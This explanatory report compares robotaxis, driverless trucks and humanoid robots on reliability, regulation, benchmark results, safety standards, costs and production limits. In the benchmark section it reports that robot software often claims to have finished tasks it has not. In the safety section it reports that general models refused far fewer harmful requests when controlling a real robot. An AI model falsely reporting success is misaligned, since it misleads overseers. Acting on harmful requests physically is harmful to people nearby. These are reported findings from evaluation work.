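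Driverless trucks are years behind robotaxis. Aurora began running trucks without a driver between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. Within weeks, the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, asked for a person to sit in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, though it said its software did not need one. By January 2026, Aurora counted about 250,000 driverless miles, including miles with an observer aboard. It had added a route from Fort Worth to El Paso, was extending it to Phoenix, and hoped to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. That fleet would be about a twentieth the size of Waymo's.

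Kodiak AI ranks first among driverless truck operators in the index that Axios reported, which gives the most weight to driverless work that earns revenue. Its first regular driverless customer, Atlas Energy Solutions, hauls sand to oil wells on private roads in West Texas. The trucks go slowly and meet little traffic, so a mistake is less likely to kill anyone. Kodiak could start earning revenue from driverless work sooner because its trucks did not need to be as reliable.

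Motorway driving is harder to automate than it looks. A loaded truck can weigh 36 tonnes and needs far more room to stop than a car, so its sensors have to recognise a stalled vehicle or a closed lane from much further away. Pulling over is also harder when the shoulder is narrow. Waymo's trouble with construction zones shows that it has not mastered freeways, even after hundreds of millions of driverless miles.

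Truck developers also have little evidence to show regulators and customers. By the 3/*n* rule, 250,000 miles without a fatal crash rules out only a rate above 12 per million miles, over 1,000 times the death rate on American roads. By June 2026, Waymo had driven about 1,000 times that distance. A truck developer can't catch up quickly with a few dozen vehicles, but it needs better evidence to justify running hundreds.

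Regulation has slowed the deployment of driverless trucks but doesn't seem to be the deciding factor. Texas allows them, and most of the industry went there. California has the country's busiest container ports, but it long barred driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds, which cut off some of the most valuable routes. The federal rule on roadside warning devices was also a minor obstacle until regulators gave Aurora a temporary waiver.

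Money became a problem partly because the trucks were so far from ready. Embark sold itself in 2023 for a small fraction of its earlier value, and TuSimple left the American market. Waymo closed its own trucking programme that year to concentrate on taxis. Both programmes had the same software experts and rich parent company, but Waymo chose the vehicle that offered the smaller saving from automation, most likely because its taxis could already carry passengers without a driver while its trucks still needed one to carry freight.

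### Which limit binds in each case

| Comparison | What stays roughly constant | Limit that appears to bind | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla and Waymo in Texas | State law | Reliability for Tesla, at least until the summer of 2026 | Tesla may have accepted more risk as well as improving its software |
| New York and Boston | High demand and the same Waymo software as elsewhere | Permission | Snow, crowded streets and scarce depots could keep fleets small after a change in the law |
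| China | Official support, apart from the 2026 suspension | Profit on each additional car; permission for new areas from spring to July 2026 | The Wuhan breakdown shows that reliability also matters |
| Driverless trucks | Permission in Texas and a large saving per vehicle | Reliability, and the miles needed to demonstrate it | Developers had less money than Waymo, which slowed their testing |

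## Whether robots will follow the path of driverless cars

Timothy B. Lee and Ajeya Cotra debated how quickly robots will spread in the magazine *Asterisk*. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first robot with a person's physical abilities and a world with 100 million to a billion affordable, repairable ones. He bases much of his reasoning on driverless cars. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, expects faster progress because she thinks today's robots mainly lack intelligence, not good bodies.

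Cotra and Lee's headline forecasts are about AI that could keep itself going if every human died, by running its own mines, chip factories and power plants. This is much harder to achieve than a useful robot. Cotra puts the chance of such AI within 10 years at better than even, while Lee's median is 50 years. A robot that could clean any kitchen by 2032 would be compatible with both forecasts. Cotra's forecast also includes a route that uses tiny self-replicating machines and no humanoids.

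### When the clock starts

Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots. Cotra asks whether "bad bodies" or "bad brains" keep them from being very useful, and leans towards brains. If she is right, better software could make existing designs useful. If production then doubled every year, she would extrapolate the trend, as people do for solar panels.

Lee agrees that costs fall predictably once mass production begins, but he doubts that today's humanoids are the product that factories will mass-produce. Their hands are much worse than human hands, and the robots break down. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days. A robot that went back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor would not pay for itself.

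They disagree mostly about whether Lee's 10 to 20 years have already begun, and less about how fast factories can expand. Cotra mentions production of 10,000 humanoids a year. If that doubled annually and no robot wore out, the total would pass 100 million after about 13 years and a billion after about 17, both within Lee's range.

Lee's range also requires working robots to spread far more quickly than working robotaxis have. Waymo has about 4,500 cars nine years after its first driverless tests, and BCG forecasts 350,000 American robotaxis 18 years after those tests.

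He doubts that most early robots will be humanoids. For most tasks, he says, a simpler machine bolted to the floor can do 90% of the work more cheaply, with a person to bring it the box of parts. He would change his mind if cheap, reliable humanoids multiplied even with poor hands, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. Cotra would predict later dates if general-purpose robot software stagnated over the next few years.

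### Brooks on touch and falling

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, is more pessimistic about humanoids than Lee. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argued that developers were training humanoids on the wrong data. Software learned to transcribe speech from huge numbers of recordings, but only after engineers had converted the sound into a form that kept what a listener needs. They could do that because telephone companies had spent decades working out how to compress a voice. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. The humanoid makers Tesla and Figure planned to rely on video of people working, which doesn't record touch.

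A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes a Swedish experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pick up a match and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

But she did light it, and she had learned to do so with a sense of touch. Software that never had one might find another way. One of Brooks's readers pointed to a woman who was born without touch and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work requires, such as finding the right object in a pocket by feel. That is a good argument against the claim that humanoids will soon match human hands, but it doesn't show that robots without touch would be useless.

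Brooks also worries about humanoids falling. A walking humanoid stays up by constantly correcting its balance with powerful motors, and when it falls, its metal legs can swing hard into anything nearby. Doubling all of a robot's dimensions multiplies its mass by eight, and because that mass also drops from twice the height, the fall releases 16 times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. He expects nobody to certify one for use among people until someone invents a safer way for it to walk.

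Brooks predicted that the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. In a later list of predictions, he wrote that the dexterity of humanoids in real use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

Brooks also thinks that people confuse the speed of research with the speed of adoption. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he estimated that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread and hardware longer. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987 and first rode in Google's self-driving car in 2012. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he gives an example from his own research, a 1985 paper on how a robot can map a place while moving through it. That idea took about 30 years to become practical.

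These histories are long partly because Brooks starts them at the first laboratory work, whereas a robot company founded today gets the mapping software for free. Brooks is optimistic about robots that are not humanoids. *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (Brooks, 2025) calls this a "golden age" for deploying robots, thanks to cheap cameras from phones and cheap motors and batteries from electric scooters. Brooks has a stake in the argument too, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask why it bothers when humanoids are coming.

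### Levine's case for robots by 2030

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor, co-founded Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose software for robots. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, an interview with Patel from the same month as Brooks's essay on dexterity, he gave a median estimate of five years until a robot could run a household by itself. He meant a robot that would, for months, have dinner ready at six and the laundry done on Saturdays without anyone supervising each task.

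Patel asked why robots wouldn't take as long as driverless cars. Levine replied that part of the difference is timing. When Google began its car project in 2009, software was bad at interpreting camera images, and developers could build a good demonstration but not a system that worked everywhere. Robot developers now start with much better perception. They can also use general AI models that can already predict, for instance, what is likely to happen to someone who walks past a "slippery floor" sign.

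He also thinks robots can learn from their mistakes more safely than cars can. Nobody would let a child learn to drive alone, but many parents would let one wash the dishes, since the worst likely result is a broken plate. A robot that drops a shirt can pick it up and try again. It can start with one job, such as making coffee, and take on the café's other jobs later. People can also teach it while it works. Levine's team found that once its software was good enough, staff could improve it further just by telling the robot which item to pick up next.

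He is most interested in when robots will start doing something customers want, because working robots collect the data that improves them. In 2025 he hoped they would start within one or two years.

Levine's business depends on investors sharing this view, and he said his forecast needed some luck. His arguments are good reasons to expect useful robots to arrive sooner after serious work begins than useful robotaxis did. They are weaker on how a robot that usually succeeds becomes one that people can leave unattended for months, the step that took so long with cars.

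### Factories, warehouses and homes

The comparison with cars depends on where the robot works. In this table, "faster" means the factor should help robots spread faster than robotaxis have. The ratings are judgements.

| Factor | Factories | Warehouses | Homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a mistake | Faster behind a fence | Faster | Mixed |
| Permission needed | Faster behind a fence, uncertain beside workers | Faster behind a fence, uncertain beside workers | Faster at first, uncertain after an accident |
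| Range of tasks | Faster | Faster | Slower |
| Value of partial competence | Mixed | Faster | Mixed |
| Available data | Slower | Slower | Much slower |
| Hardware maturity | Faster for arms, slower for humanoids | Faster for wheeled robots, slower for humanoids | Slower |
| Remote human help | Faster | Faster | Slower |

**Consequences of mistakes.** A robotaxi can kill a stranger, while a robot behind a fence mostly endangers the goods. A dropped parcel costs little, but a factory mistake can cost more because one stopped machine may hold up the whole line. At home, a broken plate is minor, but a full-size humanoid falling on a toddler is as serious as a car crash.

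A factory owner doesn't need a permit like California's robotaxi permits to use a robot that is fenced off from staff. Someone who appears to work at Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, commented on Brooks's essay that regulators treat a fenced humanoid much like any other robot. A household doesn't need such a permit either, though a serious accident could quickly lead to restrictions, as it did for Cruise.

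The United States created a different obstacle in July 2026, when its communications regulator, the FCC, put foreign-made advanced robots on its list of security risks, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots* (2026). New models, including humanoids and four-legged robots, can't get the authorisation they generally need for import or sale. Like the ban on Chinese driving software, the listing keeps out some suppliers without stopping American ones.

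**Range of tasks.** A taxi has one job in constantly changing surroundings. A factory robot can do one job in the same place all day, and a warehouse robot handles many objects with a few movements. A household has hundreds of jobs. Brooks cites his colleague Benjie Holson's list of 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do, including hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

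A robot that sorts 95% of parcels can leave the rest to a worker, whereas a taxi that drives itself for 95% of a trip still needs a driver aboard the whole way. Suppose a worker takes one minute to sort a parcel and two minutes to fix each of the robot's failures. At a 95% success rate, 60 parcels take six minutes of human work instead of an hour. At 50%, the robot saves no work. The value of a partly competent robot is harder to judge in homes, where people might pay for one that only does laundry but not for one that keeps asking for help. Starship's delivery robots show that even a machine with a single useful job can spread slowly.

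**Available data.** Car companies can record millions of people driving. The internet has no comparable store of robot movements, so Physical Intelligence has to create its own data, as its researchers explain in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. Levine estimated that the company had 10 to 100 times less data than developers use to train models on text and images, and he doesn't know how much would be enough. A factory can record the same task thousands of times, but homes all differ, and few families want strangers to study video of theirs.

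**Hardware maturity.** Waymo started with a finished car and added sensors. Industrial arms are just as mature, but Brooks says they still mostly use two parallel fingers or suction cups because nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. Humanoids are less mature, for the reasons Lee gives.

**Remote human help.** A stuck robot can usually wait for help, whereas a stuck taxi blocks traffic. In a factory or warehouse, a worker can walk over if remote staff can't solve the problem. In a home, remote help means letting a stranger see inside through a camera. A humanoid also can't switch off while it waits, because it may fall over without power.

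Warehouses come out best in this comparison and homes worst, so Levine's forecast is for the hardest of the three.

### What robots could do in 2026

Robots still do much worse in unfamiliar settings. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of software that had been trained on each task with real robots. The software sorted three items into the correct bins in 58% of attempts in the setting where it was trained, but in only 24% when the robot, the workspace or the placement of the objects changed. On towel folding, success fell from 67% to 43%. Only an easy task, moving a red bag to a bin, worked every time in a new setting.

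A broader test, RoboDojo, produced lower success rates. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that the best trained software fully succeeded in 24.4% of attempts on 18 tasks with real robots. Pi-05, a model from Levine's company, fully succeeded in 12.8%. GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model from OpenAI with no training on these tasks, fully succeeded in one of 33 trials. Those trials were an incomplete diagnostic run on fewer tasks, so that result isn't comparable with the others.

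Results in simulation are higher but vary widely between tasks. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), Astra's success rate on five sets of tasks ranged from 19% to 83.5%. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra, controlling a simulated humanoid, succeeded in 110 of 150 attempts at five tasks but in none of 17 attempts at a sixth, which involved picking up objects between tables.

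*PyRUA-REAL* (2026) shows how much depends on the task. Its software improved its own control programs and was then tested on new arrangements of objects.

| Simulated task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Pour liquid into a cup | 59% | 100% |
| Stack bowls | 0% | 86% |
| Fasten screws | 9% | 82% |
| Fold clothes | 41% | 59% |
| Make toast | 29% | 29% |
| Plug in a charger | 11% | 23% |
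| Insert a key | 0% | 18% |
| Pack objects into a box | 2% | 7% |
| Store a laptop and headphones | 0% | 0% |

Going from 0% to 86% at stacking bowls is remarkable progress, but a household robot that did everything in this table at these success rates would still need someone nearby most of the day.

Robot software is getting better at combining familiar skills in new ways. *EmbodiedRSI* (2026) reports 71.3% success on simulated household tasks that required combinations of skills absent from its training, compared with 40.1% for the best earlier method.

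One of the worst problems is the time models take to compute each move, which many simulations hide by pausing until the model finishes. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review by the group Grid Robotics, describes a test of eight models on difficult city routes. They finished safely in 19.8% of attempts when the simulation paused for them and in 0.7% when it kept running. In a test on a real robot, the system took about 100 times as long as a person, mostly because of computing time. At that speed, a robot working all night would do only a few minutes of human work.

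The software also often reports that it has finished when it hasn't. When testers stopped giving two systems feedback on whether they had succeeded, the systems' average scores fell from 83.2 to 63.5 and from 42.0 to 26.1. This weakens the case for partial competence, because the worker in the parcel example spends six minutes an hour on failures only if the robot flags them. Checking all 60 parcels at half a minute each would add 30 minutes.

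The most useful figure for a buyer would be hours between human interventions, but robot developers don't seem to publish comparable figures. According to the same review, no benchmark tests a role that lasts for days, and many headline results come from a single run.

Waymo's record suggests a benchmark for robots. Its cars in California stop for remote help about once every 200 miles, or roughly once every day and a half per car. A robot that does one task a minute for 16 hours a day would have to succeed 99.93% of the time to need help that rarely, assuming every failure required help. Except on the easiest tasks, the best results on real robots in unfamiliar settings don't yet reach 90%.

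### Safety standards for humanoids near people

Existing safety standards don't fully cover humanoids. When ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, proposed a new standard, it noted that its rules for industrial robots don't deal with the risks of moving around. Those for driverless factory trucks exclude machines that have to balance, and those for service robots don't apply in factories.

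The new standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft in mid-2026. It covers only workplaces that keep the public out or restrict access. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that helps to write the standard. That would put completion in mid-2028. A separate second part will cover how to install such robots safely in a particular workplace.

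Manufacturers may not wait. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, October 2026) reported that humanoids would leave their cages within 18 months, by about April 2028. The commenter from Agility had called 24 months "conservative" in reply to Brooks's September 2025 essay, so the expected date may already have slipped by several months.

For robots in homes, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a revision of the 2014 rules, was awaiting final approval in mid-2026. It covers physical contact between people and robots and how to assess the risks. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), it sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. Even if manufacturers follow it, families may not be able to tell whether one robot is safer than another. *Safety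 Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that standards lag behind the technology.

Standards for falls and collisions also don't cover bad decisions. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that six general models refused 72% of harmful requests in text but only 18% when they controlled a real robot. Erikk Cass of iMerit, which sells data services to AI developers, told Koetsier that humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless car companies in building systems to collect and learn from failures. iMerit would profit from closing that gap, but the lack of published intervention rates suggests he has a point.

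### Whether better general AI breaks the comparison

Unlike early driverless car developers, robot developers can use a general model that OpenAI or Google has already paid to train, and that model improves without any work by the robot developers. On RoboDojo's simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a previous-generation model with the same controls. Astra also beat all 40 publicly available programs trained specifically for robots. Other engineers then built better tools around Astra and reached 69.9% without any task-specific instructions. Most of this progress happened within about two months.

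This is good evidence for Cotra's view that brains matter more than bodies, since the simulated bodies did not change. *ManipScope* (2026) found a similar gap between models. Astra succeeded in 185 of 240 attempts (77%), and Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 58 (24%). In the parcel example, Astra's success rate would cut an hour of human work to about 28 minutes, while Gemini's would increase it to 91 minutes.

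The tasks that remain difficult fit Brooks's argument better. According to Grid Robotics, general models are weakest at precise handling, sustained contact with objects, and walking. Astra solved none of 11 locomotion tasks in one large simulated test. Tasks with keys and chargers, which people insert partly by feel, are also near the bottom of the *PyRUA-REAL* results, although tasks with screws are near the top.

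Having a person control a robot remotely can help show whether its hardware or its software is holding it back. If the person can do the job, the hardware is good enough, and better software should eventually be able to do it too. People can fold towels this way with simple grippers. But Holson points out that remote operators usually can't feel what the robot touches or control its fingers well, and he guesses that they can place things only to within one to three centimetres. For jobs that need more precision, better software alone may not help much.

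Better models should shorten the time it takes to reach Lee's working prototype. Karpathy's account implies that Tesla took 20 to 30 months to add each additional nine of reliability. At that rate, going from 90% to 99.9% would take roughly three to five years. The recent gains have been much faster, but they are mostly at the easy end, between 1% and 90%, where cars also improved quickly.

The robots still have to be built and repaired after that, though if Cotra is right, many will already exist when the software is ready. Tesla, the closest precedent, already had plenty of cars when it judged its software good enough to drive them alone, and its Texas fleet then grew more than twentyfold in five months. Humanoids could spread just as suddenly, but Tesla's cars were a mature product that lasts for years, and nobody has yet shown that a humanoid can last that long.

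## What robots cost, who buys them and how fast they could be built

Manufacturers shipped about 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). About 4,000 of them went to factories and warehouses. Factories worldwide install about 4,000 ordinary industrial robots every three days.

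### Who buys robots today

Most robots used commercially look nothing like people. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024 and had about 4.66 million in use, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited by Siemens. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study by Denain and Rivière (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many robots of each kind the world made in 2025.

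| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Research and marketing |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection, security and surveillance |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | Electronics and car factories |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | Various, including military |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | Mostly vacuum cleaners |

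Counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. The market researcher Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Another Chinese industry report put China's shipments above 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). All About Industries warns that some counts may include unfilled orders. Researchers also disagree about what a humanoid is, since some models have a human-like upper body on wheels.

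Counterpoint Research also estimated what buyers do with them.

| Use, first half of 2026 | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research and recording training data | over 60% | over 13,000 |
| Guiding visitors and other services | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing | 5% | 1,100 |

Smart Analytics Global found that over 70% of shipments went to industrial and commercial uses, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Counterpoint's last three rows add up to only 37%, so the two firms must classify many of the same robots differently. Denain and Rivière side with Counterpoint, writing that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work.

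Robots can earn money by performing in theme parks. The Chinese company AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, has more than 300 performing and guiding tours at a park in southern China and 100 helping shoppers in ASDA supermarkets, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). But this demand depends partly on novelty and is weak evidence of whether a robot can replace a worker. When AgiBot showed its robots doing production work in July, it had eight on the line, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026).

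Companies buy robots to record training data. They have people steer the robots through tasks, then use the recordings to improve the software. Local governments in China fund some of the centres that do this, so subsidies account for part of the demand. If the software never becomes good enough, these buyers will have no reason to buy more robots.

### Humanoids in factories and warehouses

Agility Robotics has one of the best-documented records of paid industrial work. Its humanoid, Digit, moves plastic bins for customers such as the logistics company GXO and the parts maker Schaeffler. Toyota's Canadian subsidiary put seven to work in April 2026, according to IIoT World. By September, Digits had logged more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). About 11 full-time employees, each working 2,000 hours a year,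 would log that many hours in nearly three years.

Agility had $1.8 million of sales in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. In *Agility Robotics*, an investor's reading of the company's stock market filing, Sankar (2026) found that nearly two thirds of those sales went to parties with a stake in Agility. Subscriptions, training and other services brought in $213,349. Even if all of that came from subscriptions, it would have paid for only about 25 months of work by one robot at the planned price.

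The company also announced more than $300 million in orders for its next model, Digit 5. Nearly all of that comes from one customer's three-year contract for 1,000 robots, which depends on the robots meeting agreed specifications. The customer also receives rights to buy Agility shares as the robots start work. This amounts to a discount, so the order is weaker evidence of demand at full price.

Figure's robot at BMW's plant in South Carolina moved more than 90,000 metal parts in 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). The work took 11 months, so the robot averaged about 26 hours a week. UBTech, a Chinese maker, said in January that its latest factory humanoid was at most half as efficient as a person (MERICS's *UBTech*). Tesla has never published a count of its Optimus humanoids. Also in January, Elon Musk told investors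 that Tesla's factories were not using them "in a material way", according to Humanoid Guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility*.

### The cost of a useful hour

A buyer wants to know what it costs to get as much work from a robot as a person does in an hour.

*Cost per useful hour = (yearly cost of the robot, repairs and supervision ÷ hours worked per year) ÷ output per hour compared with a person's*

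Agility's filing gives planned prices for Digit 5. A customer can subscribe for $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, plus $25,000 for installation. Or they can buy the robot for $200,000, plus $20,000 for installation and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Agility expects a robot to last five years. Averaged over those five years, a subscription costs $107,000 a year and a purchase $80,000.

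Agility compares its Digit robot with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits. *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a robot on subscription costs less per hour than that worker only if it works at least 68 hours a week. The robot costs about $51 an hour if it works a single shift for 40 hours a week, and about $17 if it works two 10-hour shifts a day, six days a week.

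Those figures are based on the assumption that Digit does as much in an hour as a person, which Agility has not shown. Rojas writes that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker, which is consistent with UBTech's admission. The table adjusts for this and, in the last row, adds the cost of a supervisor who costs $30.50 an hour and oversees ten robots.

| Cost per useful hour | 40 hours a week | 120 hours a week |
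|---|---|---|
| Subscription, same output as a person | $51 | $17 |
| Purchase, same output as a person | $38 | $13 |
| Subscription, half the output | $103 | $34 |
| Purchase, half the output | $77 | $26 |
| Purchase, half the output, with supervision | $83 | $32 |

If a Digit robot does half as much work per hour as a person, subscribing to one costs more than employing the worker, even if the robot runs 120 hours a week. Buying the robot instead costs slightly less than employing the worker, unless the customer has to pay for supervision.

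The assumed wage may also be too high. Sankar starts from the official median wage for American warehouse labourers, about $18.38 an hour, and gets $24 to $28 after adding benefits or an agency's fee. At that rate, a Digit on subscription that matched a person's output would have to work 73 to 86 hours a week to break even. Many warehouses don't run that long outside their busy season.

Agility told investors that a customer could recover the price of a Digit in about 1.1 years. 虎嗅网's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026) notes that this excludes installation and maintenance. With both included, payback takes about 1.4 years at 120 hours a week, or 3.7 years if the robot does half a person's work. A robot with full human output on one shift would need eight years at today's wages, longer than Agility expects it to last.

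The five-year life is uncertain. At 120 hours a week for five years, the robot would work about 31,000 hours, enough time for a car to drive 930,000 miles at 30 miles an hour. All the Digits combined have so far worked about twice that many hours. Agility also wrote down the value of its equipment, mostly deployed robots, by $2.8 million in 2025. Sankar suspects the write-down happened because Agility retired earlier models before they had lasted five years.

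Robots also need setting up. According to 虎嗅网, robots from the Chinese company Xingdong Era at first handled about 100 items an hour in a real logistics centre. After engineers spent half a year adjusting them, they reached 1,200, about the speed of a skilled worker. The published costs don't include the engineers' time. 虎嗅网 found no project that had published the robot's price, working hours, human interventions and savings together, so every estimate of this kind has to combine numbers from different places.

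Lower estimates usually leave out some costs. The consulting firm Roland Berger's widely quoted estimate of $2 an hour excludes the cost of buying or leasing the robot, according to Rojas. Rojas also cites a JPMorgan estimate of $10 to $12.

Agility Robotics told a Senate committee that a Chinese humanoid was on sale in the United States for less than $20,000, which is about $2 an hour before repairs if the robot works one shift a day for five years. Small, cheap models like this sell mainly to entertainers and researchers. If price were the main thing keeping humanoids out of factories, Chinese factories should be full of them. A lower price alone clearly doesn't make a robot useful, but the price of a stronger robot could still matter, because the small models may be too weak for heavy bins.

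### Todd's estimate of a $10,000 robot

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, asks what would happen if robots could do many human jobs. He starts from a humanoid that costs about $100,000 and production of perhaps 10,000 a year. He then applies a learning curve, in which unit cost falls by a steady percentage each time production doubles. He assumes a fall of about 20%, the same as for solar panels.

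*Cost after n doublings = starting cost × 0.8ⁿ*

Ten doublings multiply production by about 1,000, to roughly 10 million robots a year. The cost per robot falls from $100,000 to about $10,700 ($100,000 × 0.8¹⁰). Todd rounds this to $10,000, about what he says it costs to make a car.

The result depends heavily on the 20%. Todd notes that estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%.

| Fall in cost per doubling | Cost after ten doublings |
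|---|---|
| 5% | $59,900 |
| 20% | $10,700 |
| 40% | $600 |

Agility's own targets imply a rate close to Todd's. Sankar reports that the parts for one Digit cost about $150,000 and that Agility aims for $75,000 at 1,000 robots a year and $30,000 at 10,000. The drop from $75,000 to $30,000 works out to about 24% per doubling of annual production. But Agility gave these targets to investors, and it has not built robots at either volume.

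A $10,000 robot that works day and night for three years costs about 40 cents an hour. Todd doubles that for maintenance and adds three cents for electricity. Running the AI might initially cost as much as $10 an hour, but he expects better algorithms to cut this to almost nothing within six years. The total would then be under $1 an hour.

Idle time would matter much less at that price. The same robot working one 40-hour shift a week would cost only about $3 an hour, including maintenance, so even a warehouse with a single shift could afford it.

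Customers may have to wait to benefit from cheaper robot parts. Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst said the company's subscription should cost about as much as human labour, according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026). If Agility prices its Digit robot against wages, cheaper parts will first increase the company's profit, and customers will pay less only once a rival undercuts it.

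Todd assumes that robots "can truly substitute for human jobs" and that demand could then reach about a billion robots a year. He expects less demand if the robots perform badly, "as seems likely initially". He adds that some uses, as with self-driving cars, will require robots to be better than people, and that a public backlash could stop others.

The estimate also depends on people buying the robots while they are still expensive, because the cost falls only if production rises a thousandfold. After five doublings, a robot would cost about $33,000, and makers would have to sell over 300,000 a year. Government subsidies helped solar panels through this stage. Shows, research and investors' money have supported the growth of humanoids so far, but they probably can't sustain sales of 300,000 robots a year for long.

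### Could car factories make a billion robots?

Todd thinks production could reach a billion robots a year within five years if car factories switched to making them. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing about 135 billion kilograms in total. If factories could make half that weight in robots instead, at about 80 kilograms each, they would produce about 840 million a year.

Weight is a poor measure of a factory's ability to make robots. Much of a car is pressed steel, while a humanoid has dozens of small joints that must move precisely. One reader of Todd's post objected that a factory's suppliers are usually the bottleneck, and that building precise machines at scale would take 20 years. The 20-year figure is a guess, but the point about suppliers is good, and Denain and Rivière reached a similar conclusion by counting parts.

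If car factories can't convert, Todd falls back on doubling production every year, which would take about 17 years to reach a billion.

### Epoch AI's ceilings for 2030

Denain and Rivière ask how many robots the world could build if demand suddenly became almost unlimited. They assume that people still run the factories and that money is no obstacle, and they leave out robots that help build other robots.

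The six-month doubling time for humanoid production may not last, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most current buyers want robots for research or publicity. If the trend did continue, the world would be making about 75 million humanoids a year in 2031. Growth may already be slowing a little. Counterpoint expects shipments to grow 210% in 2026, which is a doubling about every seven months.

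For a better guide, they looked at how quickly factories responded to wars.

| Product | Yearly growth before the surge in demand | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 times |
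| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1 | 1.7 times |

In the most comparable cases, the surge in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Denain and Rivière imagine a similar surge for robots at the end of 2027. They expect production by then to be about 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling every nine months, which is a growth factor of about 2.5 a year. If the surge multiplied that factor by 1.4 to 2.2 for three years, production would reach roughly 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

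The comparison could be wrong in either direction. A robot that can do most manual work would be worth far more to its buyers than a tank, so companies would try harder to remove every obstacle. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made.

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think that, with unlimited money, building a robot factory would realistically take six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant could take six to ten months. To make ten million humanoids a year, the industry would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, about 20 times that of Tesla's Texas plant. It would also need 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the factories. These requirements are large but manageable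 for the world economy.

The parts are harder to get, especially reducers. A reducer is a set of precise gears between a motor and a joint that lowers speed and increases turning force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid needs six reducers of one type and four of another. The world makes about three million of the first type a year and two million of the second, so either type limits output to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if robot makers bought every reducer. The world makes enough servo motors for about 4.5 million humanoids, and cameras and batteries don't limit output.

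Better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, the motorised units that move its joints, in each hand. If other makers copied this design, each robot could need three times as many reducers or more. Rodney Brooks thinks humanoids need much better hands to be useful. If he is right, useful humanoids will also be the hardest to mass-produce.

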